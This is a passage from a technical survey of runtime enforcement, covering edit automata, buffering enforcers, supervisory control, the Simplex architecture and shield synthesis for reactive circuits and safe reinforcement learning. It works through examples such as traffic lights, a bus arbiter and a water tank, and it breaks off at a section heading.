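Edit automata can also suppress an action or insert actions that the program did not request. Ligatti and colleagues show how each ability extends the set of enforceable properties.

Suppose a policy requires users to log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. When the unauthenticated login arrives, a halting enforcer must either let it through, in which case the program may stop there and violate the policy, or halt the program, which may cut off a correct trace. An enforcer that can suppress actions can drop the first login and wait for the second.

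Insertion helps enforce a ticket rule for San Francisco's cable cars. Passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding, and showing it twice does no harm. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the enforcer inserts the action of showing it. Suppressing the boarding action would not work, because the passenger might still show a ticket afterwards, which would make the trip correct.

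Both solutions change correct traces into equivalent ones. Precise enforcement does not allow this, and Ligatti and colleagues proved that under it edit automata enforce only safety properties, just as halting does. Suppose a finite trace is incorrect but has a correct continuation. The enforcer must alter the incorrect trace, because the program could stop there. If the program instead continues correctly, the enforcer has already failed to pass on the correct trace action by action. So precise enforcement is possible only if no incorrect trace has a correct continuation.

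This result assumes that the program could produce any sequence of actions. Knowledge about the program can let an enforcer impose more properties. For example, if an earlier analysis has established that the program closes all its files before every exit, even a halting enforcer can allow a file to stay open for a while.

An edit automaton can enforce many more properties by delaying actions. It can suppress every action until the trace so far is correct, then insert the suppressed actions in their original order. Databases similarly record a transaction's intended changes and carry them out only when the transaction is complete. If all executions are finite, this method can enforce every property for which an algorithm can decide whether a trace is correct, again provided the empty trace is correct.

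For programs that may run forever, the 2005 paper by Ligatti and colleagues identifies a class called infinite renewal properties. An infinite trace $\sigma$ satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes do:

$$\sigma \in P \iff \{\,u : u \text{ is a finite prefix of } \sigma \text{ and } u \in P\,\} \text{ is infinite.}$$

If there are infinitely many correct prefixes, the enforcer releases its suppressed actions again and again, so every action eventually takes effect. If there are only finitely many, the output stops at the end of the longest one. Renewal properties include every safety property and also the liveness property that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. However, to enforce this liveness property, the enforcer suppresses everything the program does until its first audit.

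The rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires is not a renewal property. Suppose the program acquires resources 1 and 2, releases 1, acquires 3, releases 2, acquires 4, and so on forever. It eventually releases every resource, so the infinite trace is correct. But after the first step the program always holds at least one resource, so the empty prefix is the only correct finite prefix, and the enforcer would wait forever. Edit automata can enforce a few non-renewal properties, when a prefix has only one correct continuation and the enforcer can compute it.

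Suppression also assumes that the enforcer can let the program continue as if a suppressed action had taken place. Ligatti and colleagues note that this fails for an email if the program needs the reply, which will not come until the email is actually sent. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same limit for language-model agents, where buffering can enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm", but a gate that must immediately allow or block each irreversible payment cannot.

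### Buffering enforcers

*Runtime enforcement monitors* (Falcone, Mounier and Fernandez, 2011) and related work use an enforcer that stores actions in memory while the trace is incorrect and releases them when the trace becomes correct. The output is always a prefix of the input, so the enforcer can delay actions or withhold them permanently, but never insert new ones.

Falcone and colleagues use Manna and Pnueli's safety-progress classification to describe what such an enforcer can impose. The classification sorts properties by how many finite prefixes of a correct infinite trace must be good. In the formulas below, a prefix is good for $Gp$, $GFp$ or $FGp$ if $p$ holds at its last step, and good for $Fp$ if $p$ has held at some step.

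| Class | Prefixes that must be good | Example | Halting | Buffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | All | $Gp$ | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | At least one | $Fp$ | No | Yes |
| Response | Infinitely many | $GFp$ | No | Yes |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | $FGp$ | No | No |

The response class includes all safety and guarantee properties, and Falcone and colleagues show that it is exactly the class of properties that buffering can enforce. On infinite traces, its condition matches the one for renewal properties. For $Fp$, the empty trace must count as acceptable, because the enforcer outputs nothing if $p$ never happens.

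The formula $FGp$ requires $p$ to hold forever from some point on. Buffering cannot enforce this. Suppose $p$ holds for a long time. The enforcer must eventually release the stored steps, because $p$ might hold forever, which would make the trace correct. After the release, let $p$ fail for one step and then hold until the next release. If this repeats forever, the enforcer passes on the entire trace, in which $p$ fails infinitely often.

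Some properties are enforceable in theory even though they are not monitorable. For example, monitoring cannot decide the response property $G(c \to F f)$ for the cars waiting on the farm road, but a buffering enforcer can store actions and release them once every request so far has been answered.

### One trace through the three enforcers

A simplified version of a market described by Ligatti and colleagues shows the differences. The customer can browse and the market can issue a warning at any time. Whenever the customer takes $n$ apples, the next action must be to pay for $n$ apples. A trace that ends with $\mathit{take}(2)$ is incorrect, but appending $\mathit{pay}(2)$ would make it correct, so this requirement is not a safety property.

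Suppose the customer browses, takes two apples and pays for them, then takes three more and goes back to browsing without paying. The table shows what each enforcer outputs.

| Customer's action | Halting | Editing | Buffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| browse | browse | browse | browse |
| take(2) | Halts | Nothing | Nothing |
| pay(2) | | take(2), pay(2) | take(2), pay(2) |
| take(3) | | Nothing | Nothing |
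| browse | | warning, browse | Halts |
| browse | | browse | |

The halting enforcer must stop at $\mathit{take}(2)$ to remain sound, so it prevents a purchase that would have been correct. The buffering enforcer delays this purchase by one step and then completes it. After the unpaid apples, no continuation can make the trace correct, so the buffering enforcer has already output the longest correct prefix.

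The edit automaton discards $\mathit{take}(3)$, inserts a warning and lets the customer continue. Soundness and transparency do not require this response, since the input is incorrect. A designer could also program the automaton to behave exactly like the buffering enforcer. Continuing after a violation is valuable in practice, but someone has to decide how the enforcer should repair the trace.

### Supervisory control

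In control engineering, Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control theory in the 1980s for systems such as production lines, which they modelled as automata that generate events. Some events are controllable, such as starting a machine, and others are uncontrollable, such as a breakdown. After each event, a supervisor disables some of the controllable events, and the system (called the plant) can then produce any event that remains. The supervisor does not edit the plant's actions or force it to act.

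Let $L$ be the set of finite event sequences that the plant can produce, and let $K \subseteq L$ be the sequences that the specification allows, together with all their prefixes. Let $\Sigma_u$ be the set of uncontrollable events. A supervisor can restrict the plant to exactly $K$ if $K$ is nonempty and controllable, which means that

$$s \in K,\ u \in \Sigma_u,\ su \in L \ \Rightarrow\ su \in K.$$

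In words, no uncontrollable event can take the plant from an allowed sequence to a forbidden one.

For example, a tank might have levels 0, 1 and 2. The controllable event *fill* raises the level by one, and *drain* lowers it. At level 2 the uncontrollable event *spill* can occur, and the specification forbids it. The supervisor cannot prevent a spill at that level, so it disables *fill* at level 1 to keep the tank from reaching level 2. It leaves *fill* enabled at level 0 because it can still block the next *fill* at level 1.

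This supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it allows every sequence that any safe supervisor could allow. It exists because the union of controllable sets is controllable, so every specification contains a largest controllable subset (which may be empty). For finite automata, an algorithm finds this subset by repeatedly removing states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden or removed state. The theory can also require that the plant always be able to finish its task, which rules out supervisors that avoid danger by halting the plant.

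An enforcer that relies only on the trace would act too late here, as in the example of the car and the cliff. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) criticize much of the earlier work on enforcement for this in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*. A supervisor can act earlier because it has a model of the plant, and its guarantee is relative to that model.

### The Simplex architecture

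The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. A decision module normally leaves the complex controller in charge and switches entirely to the backup when the system gets close to danger. One original aim was to let engineers try new control software on a running system without risking an accident.

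The design depends on a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe forever. At each check, the decision module leaves the complex controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check lies in $R$. If the module waited until the system had left $R$, the backup might no longer be able to keep it safe.

Suppose a car approaches a cliff at 20 metres per second. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 40$ metres to stop the car. The decision module checks every half second, and the complex controller could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the car could travel 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, and would then need 44.1 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch to the backup controller unless the cliff is at least 54.35 metres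 away.

The complex controller needs no proof of correctness and can even be a learned policy. The guarantee depends instead on the backup, the decision module and the physical model. On an icy road, the brakes might slow the same car at only 2 metres per second squared, and it would then need 100 metres to stop.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a related method by Fulton and Platzer, in which a learning agent may choose only actions permitted by a strategy with a formal safety proof. If the environment violates the proof's assumptions, the agent may also choose other actions.

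Simplex interferes more than a supervisor does, because the backup takes over all the complex controller's decisions, including harmless ones. The system may perform worse until the complex controller regains control.

### The objection from hardware

Schneider, Ligatti and Falcone all assume that the trace an enforcer acts on can end or wait. Bloem and colleagues object that this does not hold for reactive hardware. A circuit must produce an output at every clock step, before the next input is known, so an enforcer attached to it cannot halt, add time steps or remove them.

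Suppose the traffic light controller from the background section gives the highway a green light at step 1 and the farm road a green light at step 2, without the required red phase between them. Halting the controller does not end the trace, because drivers still see the lights, whatever they show.

An edit automaton could insert a step with both lights red, but every later output would then be one step late. If an emergency vehicle approaches at step 3, the controller correctly outputs red for both lights, but the lights show the delayed output from step 2, so the farm road has green just as the vehicle arrives. If the automaton instead removed the faulty output, the lights would have nothing to display at step 2, because the output for step 3 does not exist yet.

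Buffering does not work here either. To enforce $G(c \to F f)$, the enforcer would have to withhold all signals from the moment a car arrives on the farm road until the controller gives that road a green light. The lights cannot stay undefined for a minute and then show a minute's worth of signals at once.

The enforcer can still change an output within the same step, as the shields of Bloem and colleagues do. But this requires an acceptable replacement at every step, and Schneider had already noted that for some safety properties there is not always one. For example, if a user must receive a resource within ten steps and the resource is still unavailable at the tenth, no substitute action satisfies the rule. A program can avoid the violation by stopping first, but this is not possible for a circuit because it has to produce its next output.

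## Shields for reactive systems

A circuit must produce an output at every step, so an enforcer for it must avoid states with no acceptable output. Identifying these states is part of reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem for circuits in 1962, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner studied it for LTL in 1989. Bloem and colleagues used the same techniques to build a small corrective component instead of a whole system.

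### Reactive synthesis and safety games

A specification for synthesis divides the variables into inputs, which the environment controls, and outputs, which the system controls. The specification is realisable if some system satisfies it whatever inputs arrive. For example, requiring the output to always equal the current input is realisable, but requiring it to equal the next input is not, because the system would have to predict that input.

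Synthesis is therefore a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses an input $i$, then the system chooses an output $o$, and a transition function $\delta$ gives the next state. In a safety game, the system wins if the play never leaves a set $F$ of safe states. Any safety automaton can serve as the game graph.

The winning region $W$ contains the states from which the system can stay safe forever. An algorithm finds it by working backwards from danger. It starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those in which some input leaves the system without a good answer:

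$$W_0 = F, \qquad W_{n+1} = \{\,g \in W_n : \forall i\ \exists o\ \ \delta(g,i,o) \in W_n\,\}.$$

The algorithm stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining set is $W$. It runs in time linear in the number of states and transitions. In control engineering, the algorithm that computes supervisors removes states in much the same way.

Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a starting state $r_0$, a second state $r_1$ and an unsafe state $r_x$. In $r_0$, the automaton stays where it is if $o$ equals $i$, and moves to $r_1$ otherwise. In $r_1$, one value of the next input leads to $r_x$ whatever the output. The algorithm starts with $r_0$ and $r_1$. It removes $r_1$, because no output can prevent the move to $r_x$ on that input, and keeps $r_0$, because setting $o$ equal to $i$ always avoids $r_1$. The next round changes nothing, so $W = \{r_0\}$.

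An enforcer for this property has to act in $r_0$, before the trace contains a violation. In $r_1$ it is too late, because the enforcer can change outputs but not inputs. In any state in $W$, every input has at least one output that keeps the state in $W$.

### Correctness and minimum interference

The shield reads the input and output of a circuit, called the design, and emits the final output in the same step. A shield is correct if it and the design together satisfy the specification. Correctness alone is easy to achieve. For the traffic lights, a shield could ignore the design and show red on both roads forever without violating any of the three requirements.

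The second demand, minimum interference, rules out this solution. The shield must pass on every output unchanged until the design produces a wrong one, meaning one that takes the safety automaton out of the winning region. After that, the shield should deviate from the design as little as possible, because the design may have useful properties that nobody wrote down, such as good traffic flow.

Whether an output is "wrong" depends on the worst case over future inputs. In the three-state example, the shield corrects an output that would lead to $r_1$, even if the next input would have been harmless.

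Bloem and colleagues also require the shield to work with any design. The synthesis procedure doesn't use the circuit as input, so the shield remains valid when engineers change the design. For certification, they would need to check only the shield or the procedure that generated it. Designers can relax this requirement if they already know that the design satisfies some of the properties. The procedure can then use this knowledge to produce a smaller shield, but if the design violates one of those properties, the shield may output anything.

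### The traffic lights in full

The first two traffic-light requirements (no green for both roads at once, and red for both in an emergency) need no memory. As before, "gr" means green for the highway and red for the farm road. If the design outputs gg without an emergency, the shield can replace it with gr, rg or rr. Suppose the designer chooses gr. With $p$ for an emergency and $h$ and $f$ for the two green lights, the corrected outputs are

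$$h' = \neg p \land h, \qquad f' = \neg p \land \neg h \land f.$$

The third requirement, a red phase whenever green changes roads, is harder. Suppose the farm road has green, there is no emergency, and the design outputs gg, which the shield could correct to rg or rr. The design then outputs gr at the next step. This is a correct continuation if the faulty output should have been rr, but a second violation if it should have been rg. The shield has no access to the design's internal state, so it cannot determine which case applies.

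Bloem and colleagues use a policy they call "innocent until proved guilty". After a wrong output, the shield tracks all the states that a correct output could have led to. If the next output is correct from at least one of these states, the shield counts no new violation and discards the states from which it would be wrong. It counts another violation only if the output is wrong from all of them.

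H stands for highway green, F for farm road green and B for both red. The table shows which states the shield tracks after each observation, and an asterisk marks a violation.

| States tracked now | Emergency and any green light | rr | gg, no emergency | gr, no emergency | rg, no emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | B* | B | H, B* | H | H, B* |
| F | B* | B | F, B* | F, B* | F |
| B, alone or with others | B* | B | H, F, B* | H | F |

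In the example, the shield tracks both F and B after the faulty output gg. If gr follows, only B fits, and the shield continues from H. If an emergency begins and the design outputs rg, neither state fits, so this is a second violation. The shield is still left with a single state, B, because the only correct output in an emergency is rr, which always leads there.

The tracked states describe what a correct design might have done. The shield must also track the lights it has actually shown, because these have to satisfy the specification. The best correction is compatible with every possibility. Here that is rr, since either road can get green after it. If the shield showed rg instead and the design continued with gr, the shield would have to deviate again to avoid changing directly from rg to gr.

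### k-stabilisation and the fail-safe mode

A tool can compute a shield that deviates "as little as possible" only if that phrase is defined precisely. Bloem and colleagues define a k-stabilising shield as one that deviates for at most $k$ consecutive steps, counting from the step with the wrong output. In the traffic example, replacing gg with rr allows $k = 1$, while replacing it with rg may require $k = 2$.

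The original definition assumes that violations are rare. If the design produces a second wrong output during the recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and never leaves it. In this mode the shield still enforces the specification, but it no longer limits its deviations from the design's output. A traffic shield with $k = 2$ would then be allowed to show red on both roads permanently. A 1-stabilising shield never enters the fail-safe mode, because its recovery ends in the step where it begins.

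In a 2017 journal article, Bloem and colleagues also define shields without a fail-safe mode. In these shields, every wrong output starts a new recovery period, so the shield can always return control to the design, however often errors occur. The construction is usually larger because the shield has to track more possible states after repeated errors.

### The five steps of synthesis

The procedure combines several small automata into one safety game:

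1. Build a violation monitor. Compute the winning region of the specification, apply the subset construction described above, and add a counter. A violation sets the counter to $k$, and each later step without a violation lowers it by one until it reaches zero. A violation while the counter is above one leads to the fail-safe state.
2. Build a validity monitor for the properties that the designer assumes the design satisfies. It records whether the design has broken this assumption.
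3. Build a deviation monitor, which needs only one bit to record whether the shield's last output differed from the design's.
4. Combine these monitors with a copy of the specification that follows the shield's own outputs. A state of this game is safe if the shield's outputs satisfy the specification and the shield has deviated only during a recovery period or in fail-safe mode. Once the design has broken an assumption from step 2, every state counts as safe.
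5. Solve the game. If the shield can win, its winning strategy is the finished circuit. Otherwise, increase $k$ by one and try again, starting from $k = 1$.

In this game, the shield's opponent chooses both the environment's input and the design's output. A winning strategy therefore works with every design, even an adversarial one.

Let $|R|$ be the number of states in the automaton for the properties to be enforced, and $|V|$ the number for the properties that the designer assumes. The game has at most

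$$\bigl((k+1)\cdot 2^{|R|}+1\bigr)\cdot 2|V| \cdot 2 \cdot |R|\,|V|$$

states. The factor $2^{|R|}$ comes from the subset construction. The number of transitions is at most the square of the number of states, which gives a running time of

$$O\bigl(k^2 \cdot 2^{2|R|} \cdot |V|^4 \cdot |R|^2\bigr).$$

For the traffic lights, $|R|$ is 4, counting the error state, and $|V|$ is 1, so the game for $k = 1$ has at most 528 states. The bound does not depend on the size of the design, but it grows exponentially with the size of the specification, so the method is practical only if the critical properties are few and simple. Bloem and colleagues expect this to be the normal case.

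### Experiments with traffic lights and a bus arbiter

Their prototype generated a 1-stabilising shield for the traffic lights in a fraction of a second. After optimisation, the shield had 5 latches, which each store one bit, and 41 logic gates. Most of its states were unreachable or equivalent, and three states are enough to produce its behaviour. Without the third requirement, the shield had 3 gates and no latches.

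The researchers attached the shield to a textbook traffic-light controller and planted two bugs that ordinary testing could easily miss. If the last car left the farm road at a particular moment, the controller switched directly from rg to gr. And when an emergency vehicle approached, only the highway light turned red. In one recorded run, the first bug appeared at step 7 and the second at step 12:

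| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Design | rg | gr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rg | rr |
| Shield | rg | rr | gr | gr | rr | rr | rr | rr |

The shield changed only the two faulty outputs. At step 7 it inserted the missing red phase, and by step 8 it could pass on the controller's output.

The second test case was an arbiter for the ARM AMBA bus, a standard connection between the parts of a chip. The arbiter decides which component may use the bus. One of its guarantees is that once a locked transfer of length four begins, no other access starts until the transfer ends. The shield for this guarantee had 4 latches and 77 gates after optimisation.

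The researchers planted a bug that made the arbiter count the first step of a transfer even if the bus was not ready. The arbiter therefore tried to start the next transfer one step too early, and the shield blocked it. The arbiter's internal counter still ran as if the blocked transfer had started, so the arbiter requested nothing more until that transfer would have finished. An entire transfer was lost because the shield changed one output. Minimum interference limits only how often the outputs differ, and the effects of a single difference can last much longer.

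A stress test on an ordinary laptop processor combined more and more of the arbiter's guarantees:

| Guarantees | States | Outputs | Smallest k | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | Unknown | Over 3,600 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | Unknown | Over 3,600 |
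| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | Unknown | Over 3,600 |

These times depend on more than the number of states. One specification with 12 states took 0.1 seconds, while another with 12 states but more outputs ran for over an hour without a result.

The prototype also handled ten common LTL specification patterns, with deadlines added where a pattern required something to happen eventually. For "$p$ occurs within 256 steps", synthesis took 33 seconds and the shield had 134 gates. A pattern that requires $p$ to occur before $r$ after certain triggers was much harder. Raising its deadline from 12 to 16 steps increased synthesis time from 5.4 to 377 seconds and the shield from 2,901 to 13,140 gates. According to the 2017 article, difficulty varies because an error leaves many possible states to track for some properties and only a few for others.

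### When no finite k exists

For some specifications, increasing $k$ never helps. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two outputs, in which the design must either produce $o_1 \land \neg o_2$ at every step or keep $o_1$ false at every step. A system can easily satisfy this by choosing one option and staying with it.

Suppose the first output is $o_1 \land o_2$, which neither option permits. The shield has to commit to one of them. If it outputs $o_1 \land \neg o_2$, the design may keep $o_1$ false from then on. If the shield makes $o_1$ false, the design may continue with $o_1 \land \neg o_2$. In both cases the design's later outputs count as correct because they fit the other option, but the shield can never pass them on, so a single violation makes it deviate from the design forever.

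A specification can be realisable and still have no $k$-stabilising shield for any $k$. In such a case, a shield can ensure correctness, but whether its interference stays bounded depends on how the design behaves after its error. Trying one $k$ after another cannot reveal this, because each failure could just mean that $k$ is too small.

Solving a Büchi game can produce a shield with a fixed limit on its recovery time. A player wins a Büchi game by visiting certain states infinitely often, and here these are the states in which the shield is not recovering from an error. Whenever a Büchi game can be won, it can be won by a strategy that needs no extra memory, and on a finite game such a strategy has a fixed maximum recovery time. The winning condition alone does not guarantee this limit, because it would also allow recovery periods of 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on. In the 2017 version,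 solving the game also yields the smallest possible $k$.

For specifications without a finite $k$, the 2017 article introduces admissible shields. An admissible shield guarantees the shortest bounded recovery where one is possible. Otherwise, it chooses a correction that allows the fastest recovery if the design's later outputs are favorable. In the example above, such a shield might output $o_1 \land \neg o_2$ and recover at the next step if the design continues the same way.

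The article reports that no k-stabilising shield exists for the three sets of arbiter guarantees that had timed out. Synthesising admissible shields with a fail-safe mode took 98 seconds for guarantees 2, 3 and 4, 45 seconds for guarantees 1, 2, 4 and 5, and 432 seconds for guarantees 1, 3, 4 and 5.

Corrections can also destroy liveness properties that the design had without the shield. Suppose an arbiter must grant exactly one of two resources after each request but always grants both. The shield may respond by granting only resource 2 every time. Each correction is valid, but resource 1 is never granted, although the faulty arbiter granted it infinitely often. Bloem and colleagues solve a more general game to find shields that preserve a chosen set of liveness properties if the design satisfies them. They do not try to enforce liveness, because a shield that intervenes only when necessary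 could always wait one more step for the required event.

### Choosing how much deviation to allow

K-stabilisation is only one way to limit interference. Wu, Zeng and Wang criticised the original version in 2016 for its handling of bursts of errors, and proposed a shield that changes as few output bits as possible at each step. In *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2020), Pandya and Wakankar let the designer state the limit as a logical formula, based on whether the design meets the requirement at each step and whether the shield deviates.

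The DCSynth tool first finds every strategy that satisfies both the safety requirement and this limit. It can then keep only the strategies with the lowest expected number of changed output bits over the current step and a chosen number of future steps. To calculate this number, it assumes that all inputs to the shield, including the design's outputs, are random and independent.

Pandya and Wakankar compared four kinds of limit on a single requirement: after each event $r$, condition $p$ had to hold until $q$ occurred, within five steps. The table gives the long-run share of steps in which the shield left the output unchanged.

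| Limit on deviations | Without minimisation | Minimised for the current step | Minimised with ten steps of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (burst shield) | 0.25 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| Never more than $k$ in a row | No shield exists | No shield exists | No shield exists |
| k-stabilising, $k = 1$ | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.857 |
| At most one deviation in any interval with at most one error | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.857 |

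No shield can satisfy the unconditional limit of $k$ deviations in a row, because the design can make more than $k$ errors in a row. For each of the other three limits, minimisation produced the same shield, so minimisation mattered more than the choice of limit. However, this result concerns one small requirement. A design with random outputs also makes errors constantly, whereas Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for rare errors.

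DCSynth was also fast, producing a burst shield for arbiter guarantees 1, 2, 3 and 5 in 0.017 seconds, compared with 191.8 seconds for a k-stabilising shield, a figure Pandya and Wakankar took from Wu and colleagues. They call the comparison only indicative because the hardware differed. A burst shield also doesn't have to keep deviations within a fixed limit, as a k-stabilising shield does.

The copied figures include a k-stabilising shield for guarantees 1, 2, 4 and 5, found after 3,992.9 seconds. This would be consistent with the 2015 attempt timing out after one hour, but it contradicts the 2017 statement that no such shield exists.

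### Shields for numerical data

The shields described so far handle only true-or-false signals. To enforce a rule about speeds or distances with earlier shields, an engineer had to translate it into such signals by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) automated this translation in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. Their specifications are LTL formulas in which conditions such as $x < 10$ can replace simple propositions. The "theory", such as integer arithmetic, defines what these conditions mean.

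In one of their examples, the environment controls an integer $x$ and the system an integer $y$:

$$G\bigl((x < 10 \to X(y > 9)) \land (x \ge 10 \to y \le x)\bigr).$$

Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the design outputs 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The first four outputs are correct. At the fifth step, $y$ must be greater than 9 because the previous input was 5, and at most 10 because the current input is 10. The shield therefore changes 11 to 10, the only value allowed.

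To build such a shield, the method replaces each condition with a Boolean variable and adds a formula that describes which combinations are possible. For example, $x < 10$, $y > 9$ and $y \le x$ cannot all be true at once. The resulting Boolean specification is realisable exactly when the original is, so existing synthesis tools can solve it. At run time, a "partitioner" translates each numerical input into Boolean form and a "provider" translates the Boolean answer back into a number.

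The shield can be based on a single Boolean controller or on the whole winning region. With a single controller, the shield overrides any design output that makes different conditions true from those the controller selected, even if the output is safe. The winning region avoids many of these needless corrections but takes longer to compute.

A simplified translation can also cause needless corrections. To save time, the method may ignore inputs that restrict the system less than others do. In the example, $x = 0$ allows $y = 2$ if the previous input imposes no condition. But the simplified translation treats 0 like the more restrictive input 9. When $x = 9$, every integer $y$ is either greater than 9 or at most $x$. When $x = 0$, the value 2 is neither, so the shield replaces it, perhaps with −1. The output remains safe, but the interference is no longer minimal.

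The size of a correction to a numerical output can also be measured, so the provider can search for the safe value closest to the design's output. This matters if the output is a steering angle or a speed. On 13 specifications from earlier work by Wu and colleagues, computing a final numerical output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 for the older method.

Some versions of the provider call a constraint solver at every step. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez (2024) warn in *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* that a solver may fail to finish on an embedded device, or may return different values for the same problem. Their synthesis method avoids calling a solver at each step by generating fixed functions beforehand, which compute each output directly.

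A small change to a numerical specification can make a shield impossible. One of their examples is

$$G\bigl((x < 2 \to X(y > 1)) \land (x \ge 2 \to y \le x)\bigr),$$

which a system can satisfy by always answering 2. If $y \le x$ becomes $y < x$, the environment can play $x = 1$ and then $x = 2$. At the second step $y$ must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no integer is. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, search for short input sequences of this kind automatically. They write out the specification for a fixed number of steps and ask a solver for inputs that defeat every possible sequence of outputs:

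$$\exists x_0, x_1\ \forall y_0, y_1:\ \neg(\varphi_0 \land \varphi_1).$$

If no fixed sequence works, they look for a strategy in which the environment reacts to the system's earlier outputs. From the result, the engineer can see which requirements conflict. In their 2017 article, Bloem and colleagues proposed similar explanations for drone operators. The shield lists safe actions for the operator, and it can show which few properties rule out a particular action and how that action could lead to a violation.

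### Continuous time and rates of change

Numerical shields still act at discrete time steps. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) identifies this as a gap, because physical systems change continuously and may need an intervention between steps.

Most shields classify single physical states as safe or unsafe, but a sudden change between two safe states can also be dangerous. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents shields that also limit rates of change. If $x_t$ is a vehicle's position at step $t$, its speed corresponds to $x_t - x_{t-1}$ and its acceleration to $x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2}$. The shield must therefore store one earlier position to limit speed and two to limit acceleration. Cano and colleagues include these past positions in each game state, which reduces the problem to an ordinary safety game. Their shield stores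 $k$ past states for a limit of order $k$, and they prove that fewer would not be enough.

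## Shields for reinforcement learning with absolute guarantees

The requirements for the traffic lights concern the controller's outputs, so a shield can always meet them by changing those outputs. A learning agent usually has to respect limits on something it controls only indirectly, such as the water level in a tank or the distance to a wall. If the safety game let the environment respond in any way, a half-full tank could overflow in a single step, and the winning region would be empty. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore add a model of the environment to the game, so the shield has to guard only against responses the model allows.

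Bloem and colleagues designed their shields for rare errors, but a learning agent that is still exploring may propose unsafe actions constantly. The agent also adapts to the shield, because each correction affects the rewards from which it learns. Recovery after a correction is simpler for an agent, because it observes the resulting state and chooses its next action from there. A circuit continues from an internal state that the shield has to estimate.

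Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as learning an optimal policy while satisfying a safety specification, both during and after training. For a self-driving car, the specification might cover lanes, red lights and speed limits, while the agent learns to reach its destination quickly and smoothly. Some shields accept a small risk, but theirs gives an absolute guarantee that no sequence of responses the model allows, however unlikely, can lead to a violation.

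### The water tank

The running example is a tank that stores hot water. The agent opens or closes a valve once per second. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and a closed valve lets in nothing. Between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out in either case. The energy needed to keep the water warm depends on the water level, but the agent isn't told how, so it has to learn which levels need little energy.

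The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, the specification is

$$\begin{aligned}
&G(\mathit{level} > 0) \land G(\mathit{level} < 100)\\
&\land\ G\bigl((\mathit{open} \land X\,\mathit{close}) \to (XX\,\mathit{close} \land XXX\,\mathit{close})\bigr)\\
&\land\ G\bigl((\mathit{close} \land X\,\mathit{open}) \to (XX\,\mathit{open} \land XXX\,\mathit{open})\bigr).
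\end{aligned}$$

Because of the valve rule in the last two lines, the actions allowed now depend on when the valve last changed.

### From the specification to the winning region

The construction has four steps.

**1. The specification automaton.** The LTL formula becomes a safety automaton with states $Q$ and safe states $F \subseteq Q$. At each step it reads an action $a$ and a label $l$, which contains the safety-relevant part of what the shield observes. For the tank, it distinguishes only three ranges: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. Its six safe states record whether the valve has been open or closed for one, two, or at least three steps.

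**2. The abstraction.** A second automaton, with states $Q_M$ and safe states $F_M$, describes how the environment can respond to actions. It is a valid abstraction if every trace the environment can produce keeps it in $F_M$. It must therefore allow every response that can happen, but it may also allow some that can't. It needs no probabilities, and it can be finite even if the environment has infinitely many states.

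The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre, and ignores the heater. With the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre per step. With the valve open, it stays the same or rises by up to 2 litres per step, and it cannot fall because the smallest inflow equals the largest outflow.

**3. The product game.** The two automata now run side by side. In each round the environment chooses a label, the agent chooses an action, and both automata move:

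$$\delta\bigl((q, q_M), l, a\bigr) = \bigl(\delta_S(q, (l,a)),\ \delta_M(q_M, (l,a))\bigr).$$

Here $\delta_S$ and $\delta_M$ are the transition functions of the specification and the abstraction. The safe states of the game are

$$F^g = (F \times Q_M)\ \cup\ \bigl(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\bigr).$$

The first part contains the states in which the specification still holds, and the second contains those in which the environment has made a move that the abstraction rules out. States in the second part count as wins for the agent, because otherwise the environment could win the game by making such a move.

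The game for the tank has 602 states. Of these, $6 \times 100 = 600$ are combinations of valve history and water level. One error state represents all losing outcomes, and one "paradise" state represents all outcomes in which the environment has broken the abstraction.

**4. The winning region.** The backward algorithm for safety games then computes the winning region $W$, which contains most of the 602 states.

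### Deriving the valve's limits

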